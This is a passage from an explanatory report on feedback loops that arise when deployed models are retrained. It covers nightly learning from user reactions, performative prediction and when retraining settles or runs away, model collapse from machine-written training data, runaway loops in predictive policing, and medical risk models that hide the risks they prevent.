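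The Microsoft researchers tested this on two small text games without telling the model the rules. In Frozen Lake the player crosses a 3 × 3 grid with two holes, and in Sokoban the player pushes a box onto a target. On Sokoban, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved 7.5% of the test maps. It solved 10.9% with raw records of past games in its prompt and 18.2% with written lessons instead. After training, with neither in the prompt, the model trained with the raw records solved 7.8% and the model trained with the lessons solved 21.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from summarising the experience before training on it.

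On Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 7.3% to 31.1% with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games. This is another reason to prefer on-policy data, since lessons from a stronger model may rely on skills that the weaker one lacks. Training on the model's own responses also preserved its general ability to follow instructions, while training on responses written by the copy with the notes steadily reduced it.

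The method is meant for deployed systems, but these tests involved no users. Users' reactions may be less reliable than a game's signal that the player has fallen into a hole, because users may not know whether an agent succeeded and may be polite when it fails.

### When learning on the job decays

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examines how such errors affect a model over many updates. A small language model works on 30 tasks per simulated day. A simulated user reacts to each attempt, and a judge decides which attempts are good enough to learn from. Each night the model trains on that day's accepted attempts and on recent earlier ones, and it starts the next day with the updated parameters. Training changes only a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter. Kongsilp completed 127 such runs, the longest lasting a simulated year.

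Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. The model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, started at about 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of test requests. After 14 days, the average score depended heavily on the judge:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
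| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23 |
| No learning at all | 14 |

The self-judging models had scored much higher a week earlier. On day 7 they averaged 55 when they judged without the user's words and 45 when they judged with them, while models trained on the true outcome averaged 62. A team that stopped measuring after a week would have missed the decline. In five year-long runs, models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back near their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. One model trained on true outcomes for a year finished at 61. Three adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning did not stop the decline.

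Kongsilp then replaced self-judgement with a separate model that rated each attempt from the user's reaction and stayed fixed during a run. With simulated users who behaved more like real people, three of five runs collapsed to between 0 and 3 on the first day. In each of those three, the model had learned on the first night from between one and three failed attempts that ended politely. In one, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the rating model gave the attempt the top score.

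A revised reader first checked whether the reaction gave a clear verdict on the result. On 2,622 recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups mistaken for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. The test was not fully independent, because Kongsilp had designed the revision after seeing the failures, and its instructions contained an example almost identical to the loafers case. Four of the five new runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more for the models trained on true outcomes. The cause of this slower decline is unknown. A run that used true outcomes but learned from only two attempts a day would show whether the shortage of lessons caused it.

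Even reading users' reactions perfectly doesn't help if the users can't see the result. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service job in which success depends on a database that the customer never sees. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for bookings it had got wrong, and 80% of the attempts accepted on the basis of their reactions were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed fell from 23% to 4%.

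Training on true outcomes wasn't safe there either, as it lowered the same model's score from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of the successes it trained on came from airline tasks. Its score on those tasks rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. With three runs and 20 to 40 test tasks per subject, only the telecom change is clearly larger than the noise. That drop suggests that a model trained only on its successes may lose skills those successes don't use.

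The collapses on WebShop may overstate the danger for other systems. The models there mostly learned to complete a purchase. They bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes, but the products matched the requests no better than before. One bad example can easily undo such a simple habit, particularly when a night's training contains six examples or fewer. Cursor trains on billions of tokens at a time, so a single misread reaction would matter far less, though a bias shared by thousands of users would not average out. Programmers can also run the code they receive, and politeness affects whether they keep an edit less than it affects what they write. Kongsilp recommends learning from what users do, such as buying or returning a product, though he hasn't tested this over long runs.

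The clearest evidence that wrongly accepted failures cause collapse comes from the first night, when all the models were about equally good. Of 20 WebShop runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or below. Among the other 13, the only one to end below 28 had never learned from anything. Over the full two weeks, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs. Part of that correlation is circular, because a model that has got worse fails more often, which leaves more failures among the attempts from which the judge chooses the next night's lessons.

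## Working out whether repeated retraining settles or runs away

The self-judging models in Kongsilp's simulated shop got worse as they trained each night on their own attempts. Other systems affect their training data less directly, by changing what people do. In both cases, the team needs to know where repeated retraining will lead. For simple models, they can work this out on paper.

### When a prediction changes its own outcome

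Performativity is the influence of a deployed prediction on the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that rates an applicant as risky and therefore charges more interest, which makes a default more likely. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers avoid a road they expect to be jammed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls the first kind of loop self-fulfilling and the second self-negating. It also separates drift that a model causes from drift with an outside cause, such as an ageing population, though a drift alarm reacts to both in the same way.

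Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from deploying it. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it generates:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

The model with the lowest performative risk is the performative optimum. Ordinary retraining does something simpler, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation:

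next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

Each round of retraining fits a model to the latest data without accounting for how that model will change the data. If the best model for the latest data is the one that generated them, retraining returns the same model, and the cycle has reached a stable point.

### A condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

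ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the smallest average shift that would turn one dataset into the other. If raising every predicted viewing time by one minute raises actual viewing by half a minute, ε is 0.5.

The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss has anywhere. With a sharply curved loss, a small change in the data moves the best parameters only slightly. With a nearly flat one, the best parameters can jump a long way. The smoothness β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit. (Perdomo and colleagues put the same limit on changes in the parameters.)

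For a model that predicts a single number θ and has the squared loss (y − θ)², the slope is 2(θ − y). It changes by 2 for each unit of θ or y, so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. Retraining then settles if a one-unit change in the prediction moves the outcome by less than one unit.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, seven retrainings remove more than 99% of the original distance, but if it is 0.95, the same reduction can take 90 retrainings.

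The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to settle when any of the three assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues constructed an example of failure for each assumption. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the zeros gives a prediction of 0, which produces ones, and the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic service whose users all follow its advice would have this problem.

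The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem guarantees nothing for many of the systems described so far. It also gives no guarantee when the model's influence is large. But real data often include cases that the model doesn't affect, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that these help retraining settle. If at least a share α of the data never responds to the model, the factor εβ/γ is multiplied by 1 − α. An influence of 1.2, which is too strong for the guarantee, drops to 0.9 if a quarter of the training data come from unaffected cases. A holdback group could supply such cases if the team also trains on its outcomes.

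### The retraining recursion

Moritz Hardt, one of Perdomo's co-authors, has since analysed strong influence directly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes have a component that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal. In his example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The signal is the video's quality, but the prediction matters too, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predicted viewing times. For each video,

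average outcome = a × signal + b × current prediction

where a is the strength of the signal and b the strength of the feedback. Self-fulfilling predictions have a positive b and self-negating ones a negative b.

The platform retrains by choosing a new prediction f for each video that minimises the average of

(f − outcome)² + d × f²

The second term is a regularisation penalty, which makes large predictions costly. The sum is lowest where its slope is zero, so 2(f − average outcome) + 2df = 0, which gives f = average outcome / (1 + d). Substituting the formula for the average outcome gives the recursion

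next model = (a × signal + b × current model) / (1 + d)

A stable point is a value that this step leaves unchanged. Setting the next model equal to the current one gives

stable point = a × signal / (1 + d − b)

The distance from the stable point is multiplied by b/(1 + d) in each round. Retraining therefore settles if b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d, and otherwise fails to settle unless it happens to start at the stable point. With a and the signal both equal to 1 and a first model that predicts 0, the next four models are:

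| Feedback b | Penalty d | Next four models | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.98, 1.09 | Settles at 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | Settles at 0.67 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | Swings more and more widely |

In the first row, the model settles at twice the signal. The second row also has a stable point, at −5, but every retraining moves the model further from it.

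The third row shows regularisation damping the feedback. Engineers normally use such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise in a small dataset. Here it limits how strongly the model reacts to changes it caused in the data, and it would be needed even with unlimited data. A penalty of 1 raises the curvature of the loss from 2 to 4 but leaves the loss's response to the data at 2, so the limit on the feedback in the earlier condition rises from 1 to 2.

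The penalty makes the predictions too low. When the third model settles at 1.25, the average outcome is 1 + 1.2 × 1.25 = 2.5, twice the prediction. If a team noticed this gap and doubled every prediction before deployment, it would cancel the penalty, and the predictions would run away as in the second row.

If only the ranking of the videos matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions approach the signal's ranking no matter how strong the positive feedback is, unless they start out exactly opposite to the signal. In his example, a click depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, and repeated retraining eventually settles on the quality ranking. How long this takes depends on b/(a + b), which is 0.9 here. The mismatch between the predictions and the signal can be measured as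 an angle, which is 0° when they are proportional and 90° when they are unrelated. Starting from 90°, Hardt's bound guarantees an angle below 10° after 24 retrainings, which take two years if the platform retrains monthly.

### Measuring the feedback from two retrainings

The recursion also gives a way to estimate b. Subtracting one round from the next removes the signal, because it contributes the same amount to both. With three successive models f₀, f₁ and f₂,

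b = (1 + d) × (f₂ − f₁) / (f₁ − f₀)

In the third row of the table, the first three models are 0, 0.5 and 0.8, so the first step is 0.5 and the second is 0.3. Dividing the second step by the first gives 0.6, and multiplying that by 1 + d = 2 gives the correct b of 1.2. The signal's contribution is then (1 + d) × f₁ − b × f₀ = 1. For a model that makes predictions about many videos, Hardt combines the steps for all the videos into one estimate.

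Once b is known, Hardt points out, a team can stop retraining and go straight to the stable point. In the first row, the models 0, 1 and 1.5 are enough to give a b of 0.5 and a stable point of 2. But this shortcut is dangerous if b is above 1. In the second row it leads to −5, which is impossible as a viewing time, and a video of twice the quality would get −10, so better videos would rank lower.

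The estimate is most accurate while the model is still changing substantially between retrainings. Suppose sampling error adds 0.025 to the middle of three models in the first row. Early on, the models 0, 1.025 and 1.5 give an estimate of 0.46, close to the true 0.5. Later, the same error gives 1.75, 1.9 and 1.9375, and the estimate falls to 0.25. Outside changes also distort the estimate. If the signal rises from 1 to 1.2 between the two retrainings, the models are 0, 1 and 1.7, and the estimate is 0.7. A team could check for such changes by repeating the estimate over several rounds, or by comparing similar cases that received different predictions at the same time.

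### Where the assumptions fail

The recursion assumes that outcomes respond linearly to predictions. Hardt shows that some curved responses fit too, if the loss function matches them. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a click, the same recursion holds for the score that the logistic formula converts into a probability. The runaway scores 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 become probabilities of 73%, 90%, 97% and 99.5%. Users click at those rates because the predictions cause the clicks, so the runaway looks to the team like a model that has become very confident and accurate. This analysis doesn't cover responses with a sudden jump, like the one that made the model alternate between 0 and 1.

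For the ranking to match the signal, the feedback must also be equally strong for every item. Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.5, perhaps because of an eye-catching thumbnail, while video B has a quality of 1.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2. With a = 1 and no penalty, A settles at 1/0.5 = 2 and B at 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. The worse video ranks first, and further retraining won't change that. Hardt notes that in such cases the stable point no longer has to be proportional to the signal. His conclusion that the ranking survives therefore applies only to uniform feedback, which seems unlikely on a real platform.

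The signal must also be independent of the model. If video makers copy whatever the platform promotes, quality starts to depend on past predictions. When that dependence is linear and immediate, it adds to b. A platform with a measured feedback of 0.8 would cross the limit of 1 if imitation added 0.3. Slow effects are harder to include, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. That assumption fails if viewers form a habit between the two deployments. If the signal keeps changing for outside reasons, retraining can still erase the effects of the first model, but it may never reach a fixed point.

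Every kind of case must also remain observable. Retraining can make some videos rare and others common without changing the recursion, as long as each one still gets some views. If the platform stops showing a video altogether, it has no new outcomes to average. The lender that refused all self-employed applicants likewise gets no new outcomes for them, so no penalty can correct its estimate of their risk.

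The recursion describes training on unlimited data. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues can guarantee only that the model ends up near the stable point. This guarantee requires a sensitivity below half the previous limit and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Stable but wrong

A stable point means only that the model fits the data it helps to produce. In the first row of the table, the settled model predicts 2 and the average outcome is 2, so it would pass any accuracy test on live data, even though the model itself causes half of that outcome.

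Some systems have several stable points. Suppose a lender charges 8% interest if the predicted chance of default is below 10%, and 20% otherwise. A certain group of borrowers defaults 6% of the time at the low rate and 15% of the time at the high one. If the model predicts 6%, the lender charges them the low rate and 6% default, but if it predicts 15%, the lender charges the high rate and 15% default. Retraining therefore confirms whichever prediction came first, although the borrowers would prefer the model that predicts 6%, and the lender might too. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the jump in interest rates makes the sensitivity unlimited.

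The performative optimum isn't necessarily what anyone wants either. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With values chosen for this example, the forecast for heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.25θ. The stable point is θ = 0.267, where the forecast and the true probability are both 76.7%. The optimum is θ = 0.4, where the forecast is 90% and the true probability is 80%. The forecast at the optimum is ten points too high, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 compared with 0.179) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Minimising performative risk can therefore reward a model for steering people towards predictable behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points and optima lie close together when the loss is well behaved and the sensitivity is small, so the difference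 matters most for systems that strongly influence what they predict.

Falling error can be a sign of a feedback loop. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) describe how the distribution of a model's errors changes over repeated training. In a positive loop, where users follow the predictions closely, the errors shrink towards zero. In the opposite case, which they call error amplification, the errors spread out without limit. They checked the theory on two synthetic datasets. A team that watches only the error rate would notice error amplification but would probably mistake a positive loop for an improvement in the model.

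### Training on text that models wrote

Language models affect their future training data in an especially direct way, because people publish what the models write and developers collect it. Suppose a share λ of each new training set comes from the current model and the rest from people. With perfect training on unlimited data, Hardt shows,

next model = (1 − λ) × human text + λ × current model

where each term stands for the probabilities of the next word. This is the recursion again, with a = 1 − λ, b = λ and no penalty. The stable point is (1 − λ)/(1 − λ) = 1 times the signal, so here retraining does settle on the right answer. With 10% human text, the remaining error falls by a tenth each round and halves in about seven. The human share can even shrink over time, provided that the shares from all the rounds add up to an unlimited total.

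Under the formula, nothing changes if λ is 1, because each model copies the previous one perfectly. Real models copy imperfectly. If one document in 1,000 is about a rare subject and a model generates 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them is about it. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn about the subject, and neither can any later model. Losing rare content is the first stage of model collapse, in which generative models degrade as they train on their predecessors' output.

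In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed this with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, then had it continue every 64-token passage with 64 new tokens. The continuations formed an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated the process for several generations, in five separate runs.

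They measured perplexity on the original test articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. For generations trained without any real articles, the paper describes the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or an increase of 20 to 28 points. Either way, the later models remained better than the untuned one. In a second experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. But those models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real articles may not explain the whole difference.

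The averages understate how much the text degraded. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers tried penalising repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely throw old data away. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a dataset as large as the original, and the next model trained either on that dataset alone or on it combined with the original stories and all earlier generated data. The loss on test stories rose in every configuration when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell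 when data accumulated.

They also compared the strategies in a mathematical model of linear regression. If the first model's error is 1, then by round ten it is:

| Training data in round ten | Error |
|---|---|
| One batch, all from the previous model | 10 |
| Ten batches, all from the previous model | 2.9 |
| The real batch plus nine generated ones | 1.55 |
| Ten real batches | 0.1 |

With accumulation, batch i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With only a larger dataset (second row), the error still grows slowly without limit. The last row, an extra calculation for the same set-up, shows how much better new human data would have been.

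The table also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse in their theory as error that grows without limit, which accumulation does prevent. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as much more error than the same amount of natural data would give. An error of 1.55 instead of 0.1 easily meets that definition.

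Their experiments with other data gave less clear results. With accumulation, a model that generated the shapes of molecules performed about the same over eight rounds, but one that generated faces still got worse, though much more slowly than with replacement. Its faces lost minor features such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" TinyStories, so the language results provide little evidence about the rarer features of human writing.

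In Hardt's analysis, keeping old data as the pool grows also preserves the first model's errors. If 10% of each addition is fresh human text, halving the remaining error eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed, compared with seven rounds when developers discard old output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with entirely real data. Keeping old data therefore protects a good starting dataset, but a team whose early data were biased would do better to remove the old model-written examples and keep the human ones.

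Bias can also grow when models supply only the labels. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a photo collection to which people add m labels and the current model adds k labels in each round. If training never makes a model more biased than its data by more than δ, they prove that the total increase in bias is at most

(m + k)/m × δ

With a δ of two percentage points, the limit is four points if people supply half of the new labels and 20 points if they supply a tenth.

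Whether repeated retraining settles or runs away depends largely on how the model chooses its output. In one of their examples, photos of female healthcare workers contain no clue to the person's job, and two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likeliest label labels everyone a nurse. If it supplies half of the new labels, the share of nurses in the data drifts from 67% towards 83%. A model that picks labels at random in the observed proportions keeps the share at 67%, but it labels only 56% of individual photos correctly, compared with 67% for the first model. A team that chooses models by accuracy would therefore pick the first, even though it distorts the data used for later retraining.

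Taori and Hashimoto found the same pattern in generated text. Toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds. They grew much more with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, than with random sampling. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which may have made their collapse worse. But beam search can't be the whole explanation, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues used random sampling and still saw the loss rise when they replaced the data.

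More recent work disagrees about how much human data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that collapse is inevitable without real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that developers may have to add fresh real data in every round. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on an artificial distribution stayed stable with 90% fresh data, a far higher share than most deployed systems could expect. *ForTIFAI* (2025) instead changes the loss function to ignore tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to be machine-written. This delays collapse but doesn't prevent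 it; the paper reports that its models tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

All these remedies are easier to apply if developers know which text people wrote. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation system because they feared training on it later. A company can also identify its system's output from its own log, which records the model version for each output. Neither method identifies text from other companies' models, and a model's draft that a user has lightly edited is partly the model's writing and partly the user's.

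## Recognising feedback that confirms or erases its own evidence

Calculating where retraining leads is only possible once a team knows that a loop exists and which part of the training cycle it passes through. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the loops in them into five types:

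| The loop runs through | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up for the next decision | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| The individual | What the person is actually like | A reader's political opinions shift towards the articles a site recommends |
| The features | What the system measures about the person | A borrower's credit score rises after a repaid loan |
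| The model's training data | Which cases get a recorded outcome | An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them |
| The outcome | The event that the model predicts | A user clicks on a video only because the site recommended it |

Several loops can run at once, and lending can have all five. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which loops are present. Reweighting a log by its propensities can correct for outcomes being recorded in only some cases, but it can't bring back users who have left or undo a change in someone's opinions.

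Engineers often call feedback loops positive or negative, but Pagan and colleagues point out that some people use the terms to mean "amplifying" and "damping" and others to mean "good" and "bad". For an audit, it is more useful to ask whether the model's decisions add or remove evidence for its predictions.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 11 incidents in area A and 10 in area B. Each day the department sends its only patrol to the area with more recorded incidents. The patrol finds one crime wherever it goes, and nothing else adds to the record. After 100 days the record is 111 to 10, and a model trained on it would place 92% of all crime in area A, because no officer was in area B to record the crime there. More data makes this error worse, yet a model that predicts where the next incident will be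 recorded is right every day.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this pattern in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. It treats crimes like earthquakes, which are often followed by aftershocks:

predicted rate in an area = μ + Σ θω × exp(−ω × days since each past incident)

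Here μ is the area's background rate, θ is the number of further crimes expected to follow each incident, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.1, each incident adds 0.05 crimes a day at first and half as much after a week. The formula doesn't include residents' race or income, but it can't distinguish an area with more crime from an area with more recorded crime.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. For comparison, they used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, while estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

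In that result, the algorithm was only passing on a bias already in the records, so there was no feedback loop. To simulate one, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra incidents into the next day's forecast. The predicted gap between the targeted areas and the rest then kept growing. Since the 20% was an assumption, the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

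PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any of the company's actual predictions. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum explains that she and Isaac chose drug crime because they could check the police records against the health survey. Other critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home. She answers that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. The second answer is stronger, because the 20% simulation never uses those estimates.

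### Why a small difference can take over

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the loop mathematically as an urn containing one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Each area's chance of being patrolled is therefore proportional to its recorded incidents, which is less extreme than always choosing the area with more incidents.

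If crime is equal and the urn starts with 11 balls for A and 10 for B, the share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(11, 10) distribution. The average is 52%, and about two-thirds of the time the share ends up between 42% and 63%. B finishes ahead in 41% of cases. Neither area takes over, but the department never learns that crime is equal, because early luck fixes the shares.

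When crime rates differ even slightly, one area eventually takes over. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, all patrols eventually go to B. This can take an extremely long time. If the two records start equal and we ignore chance, B's record has grown 12.6-fold by the time A's has grown tenfold, and B still gets only 56% of the patrols. Deleting old records speeds this up, because new incidents then make up more of the total. Ensign and colleagues included such deletion in their simulations and called it "limited memory", which is another meaning of the term.

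They then used the Oakland data to compare the area with the most recorded incidents (609) with the second (379), and with a randomly chosen area that had only 7. The table shows the share of patrols that the first area should get, based on estimated drug use, and the share it gets in the model:

| First area compared with | Correct share | Only patrols' discoveries recorded | Discoveries and residents' reports, weighted equally |
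|---|---|---|---|
| Second area | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Random area | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the paper's equations. They show that residents' reports remove most of the error, as long as residents in every area report crime at the true rate.

To remove the rest, Ensign and colleagues discard some of the discovered incidents. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the department discards 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those they find in B. Suppose patrols find one crime a day for 100 days. The department keeps 9 of the 90 found in A and 9 of the 10 found in B, so the training data correctly show equal crime. This has the same effect as inverse propensity scoring, and the same weakness. In the first example the patrol went to A every day, so the department would discard every incident and learn nothing.

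Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated year-long runs. The shares varied wildly from run to run without the correction. Applying it kept them around the correct values, though they were still noisy. The correction only filters the algorithm's input, so it is practical for a department that can't modify the software it bought. But the analysis assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true amount. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might not work otherwise.

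### Evidence from Los Angeles and Baltimore

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) report in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most forecasting systems focus on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary. Any feedback loop would then direct officers towards places where people call the police. They analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas selected by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The choice between the two was random, and officers did not know which had been used. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. About twice as many arrests took place inside the algorithm's target areas as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also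 had more crime. Relative to crime, arrests in the algorithm's areas were about the same as in the analysts' areas in two divisions and lower in the third.

This is the only field experiment among the policing studies here, but it doesn't test for a loop. The treatment changed from day to day within the same division, so a gradual build-up of records would have affected both the days that used the algorithm and the days that used analysts. The analysts may also have relied on biased records, and Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether arrests were biased to begin with. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm.

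Data from residents' reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the model predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crime, whatever the actual crime rate.

In their own simulation, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with the older method it was meant to improve on, which sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. They replayed 300 days of Baltimore crime records, starting in January 2019. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and only detected or reported crimes entered the next day's training data. The researchers tried all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, reports from residents or none, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

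Averaged over the whole period, PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods. But its bias grew faster, and by the last day the older method, trained on a year or more of records, was the most accurate in six settings. In some settings the loop sent a growing share of officers to white neighbourhoods, so a team can't assume from earlier studies which group a loop will harm. The simulation has the same difficulty as the systems it tests, because its "true" crimes were police records.

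Researchers also disagree about whether the data or the model causes the loop. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues argue in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that the choice of model can create a biased loop even if the data are unbiased. Semsar and colleagues report that hotspots appeared in Chapman and colleagues' simulation even when crime was completely random, but disappeared when the new records no longer fed back into the model. They reply that the simulated police patrolled only the ten highest-ranked areas, so the shortage of patrols could have produced the hotspots. The example with 11 and 10 incidents supports this reply, because the damage there comes from sending the only patrol to the top-ranked area, and any model that ranked the areas by their records would send it to the same place.

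Several cities have since given up such systems. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland banned it in January 2021.

### Treatment that hides the risk

Patrols can also lower recorded crime by preventing it. With a typical amount of patrolling in the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4% in the algorithm's target areas and 3.5% in the analysts', though Brantingham and colleagues warn that the difference between the two could be due to chance. If a department retrained a model on those figures without accounting for the patrols, the model would underestimate the risk in the best-chosen areas.

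This problem is most serious in medicine, where the whole purpose of a risk score is to prevent the harm it predicts. Take an invented hospital ward that sees 1,000 patients a month, 100 of whom have a certain abnormal blood result. Without early treatment, 40 of these 100 get dangerously worse, and with it only 4 do. Of the other 900 patients, 45 (5%) get worse. A model trained on last month's records correctly puts the risk for the 100 at 40%. It alerts staff to anyone with a risk of 20% or more, and they treat every patient it flags. If the hospital retrains the model each month on the previous month's data, the following happens:

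| Month | Predicted risk with the abnormal result | Early treatment | Patients who get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | No | 40 of 100 |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 4 of 100 |
| 2 | 4% | No | 40 of 100 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 4 of 100 |

After the first month, patients with abnormal results appear slightly safer in the data than patients with normal ones. The retrained model stops the alerts, and 36 more patients get worse than in the month before.

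Training on the full history delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. The estimate drops to 22% after one month of alerts and to 16% after two, so the alerts stop in the third month. That month 40 patients get worse, which brings the estimate back to 22%, and the alerts resume. In the long run the estimate stays near the 20% threshold, and the ward leaves these patients untreated in about four months out of nine. On average 20 of them get worse each month, five times as many as if the hospital had kept the first model. With a year of records from before the model, the alerts would first stop after 16 months, when the team might no longer suspect the model.

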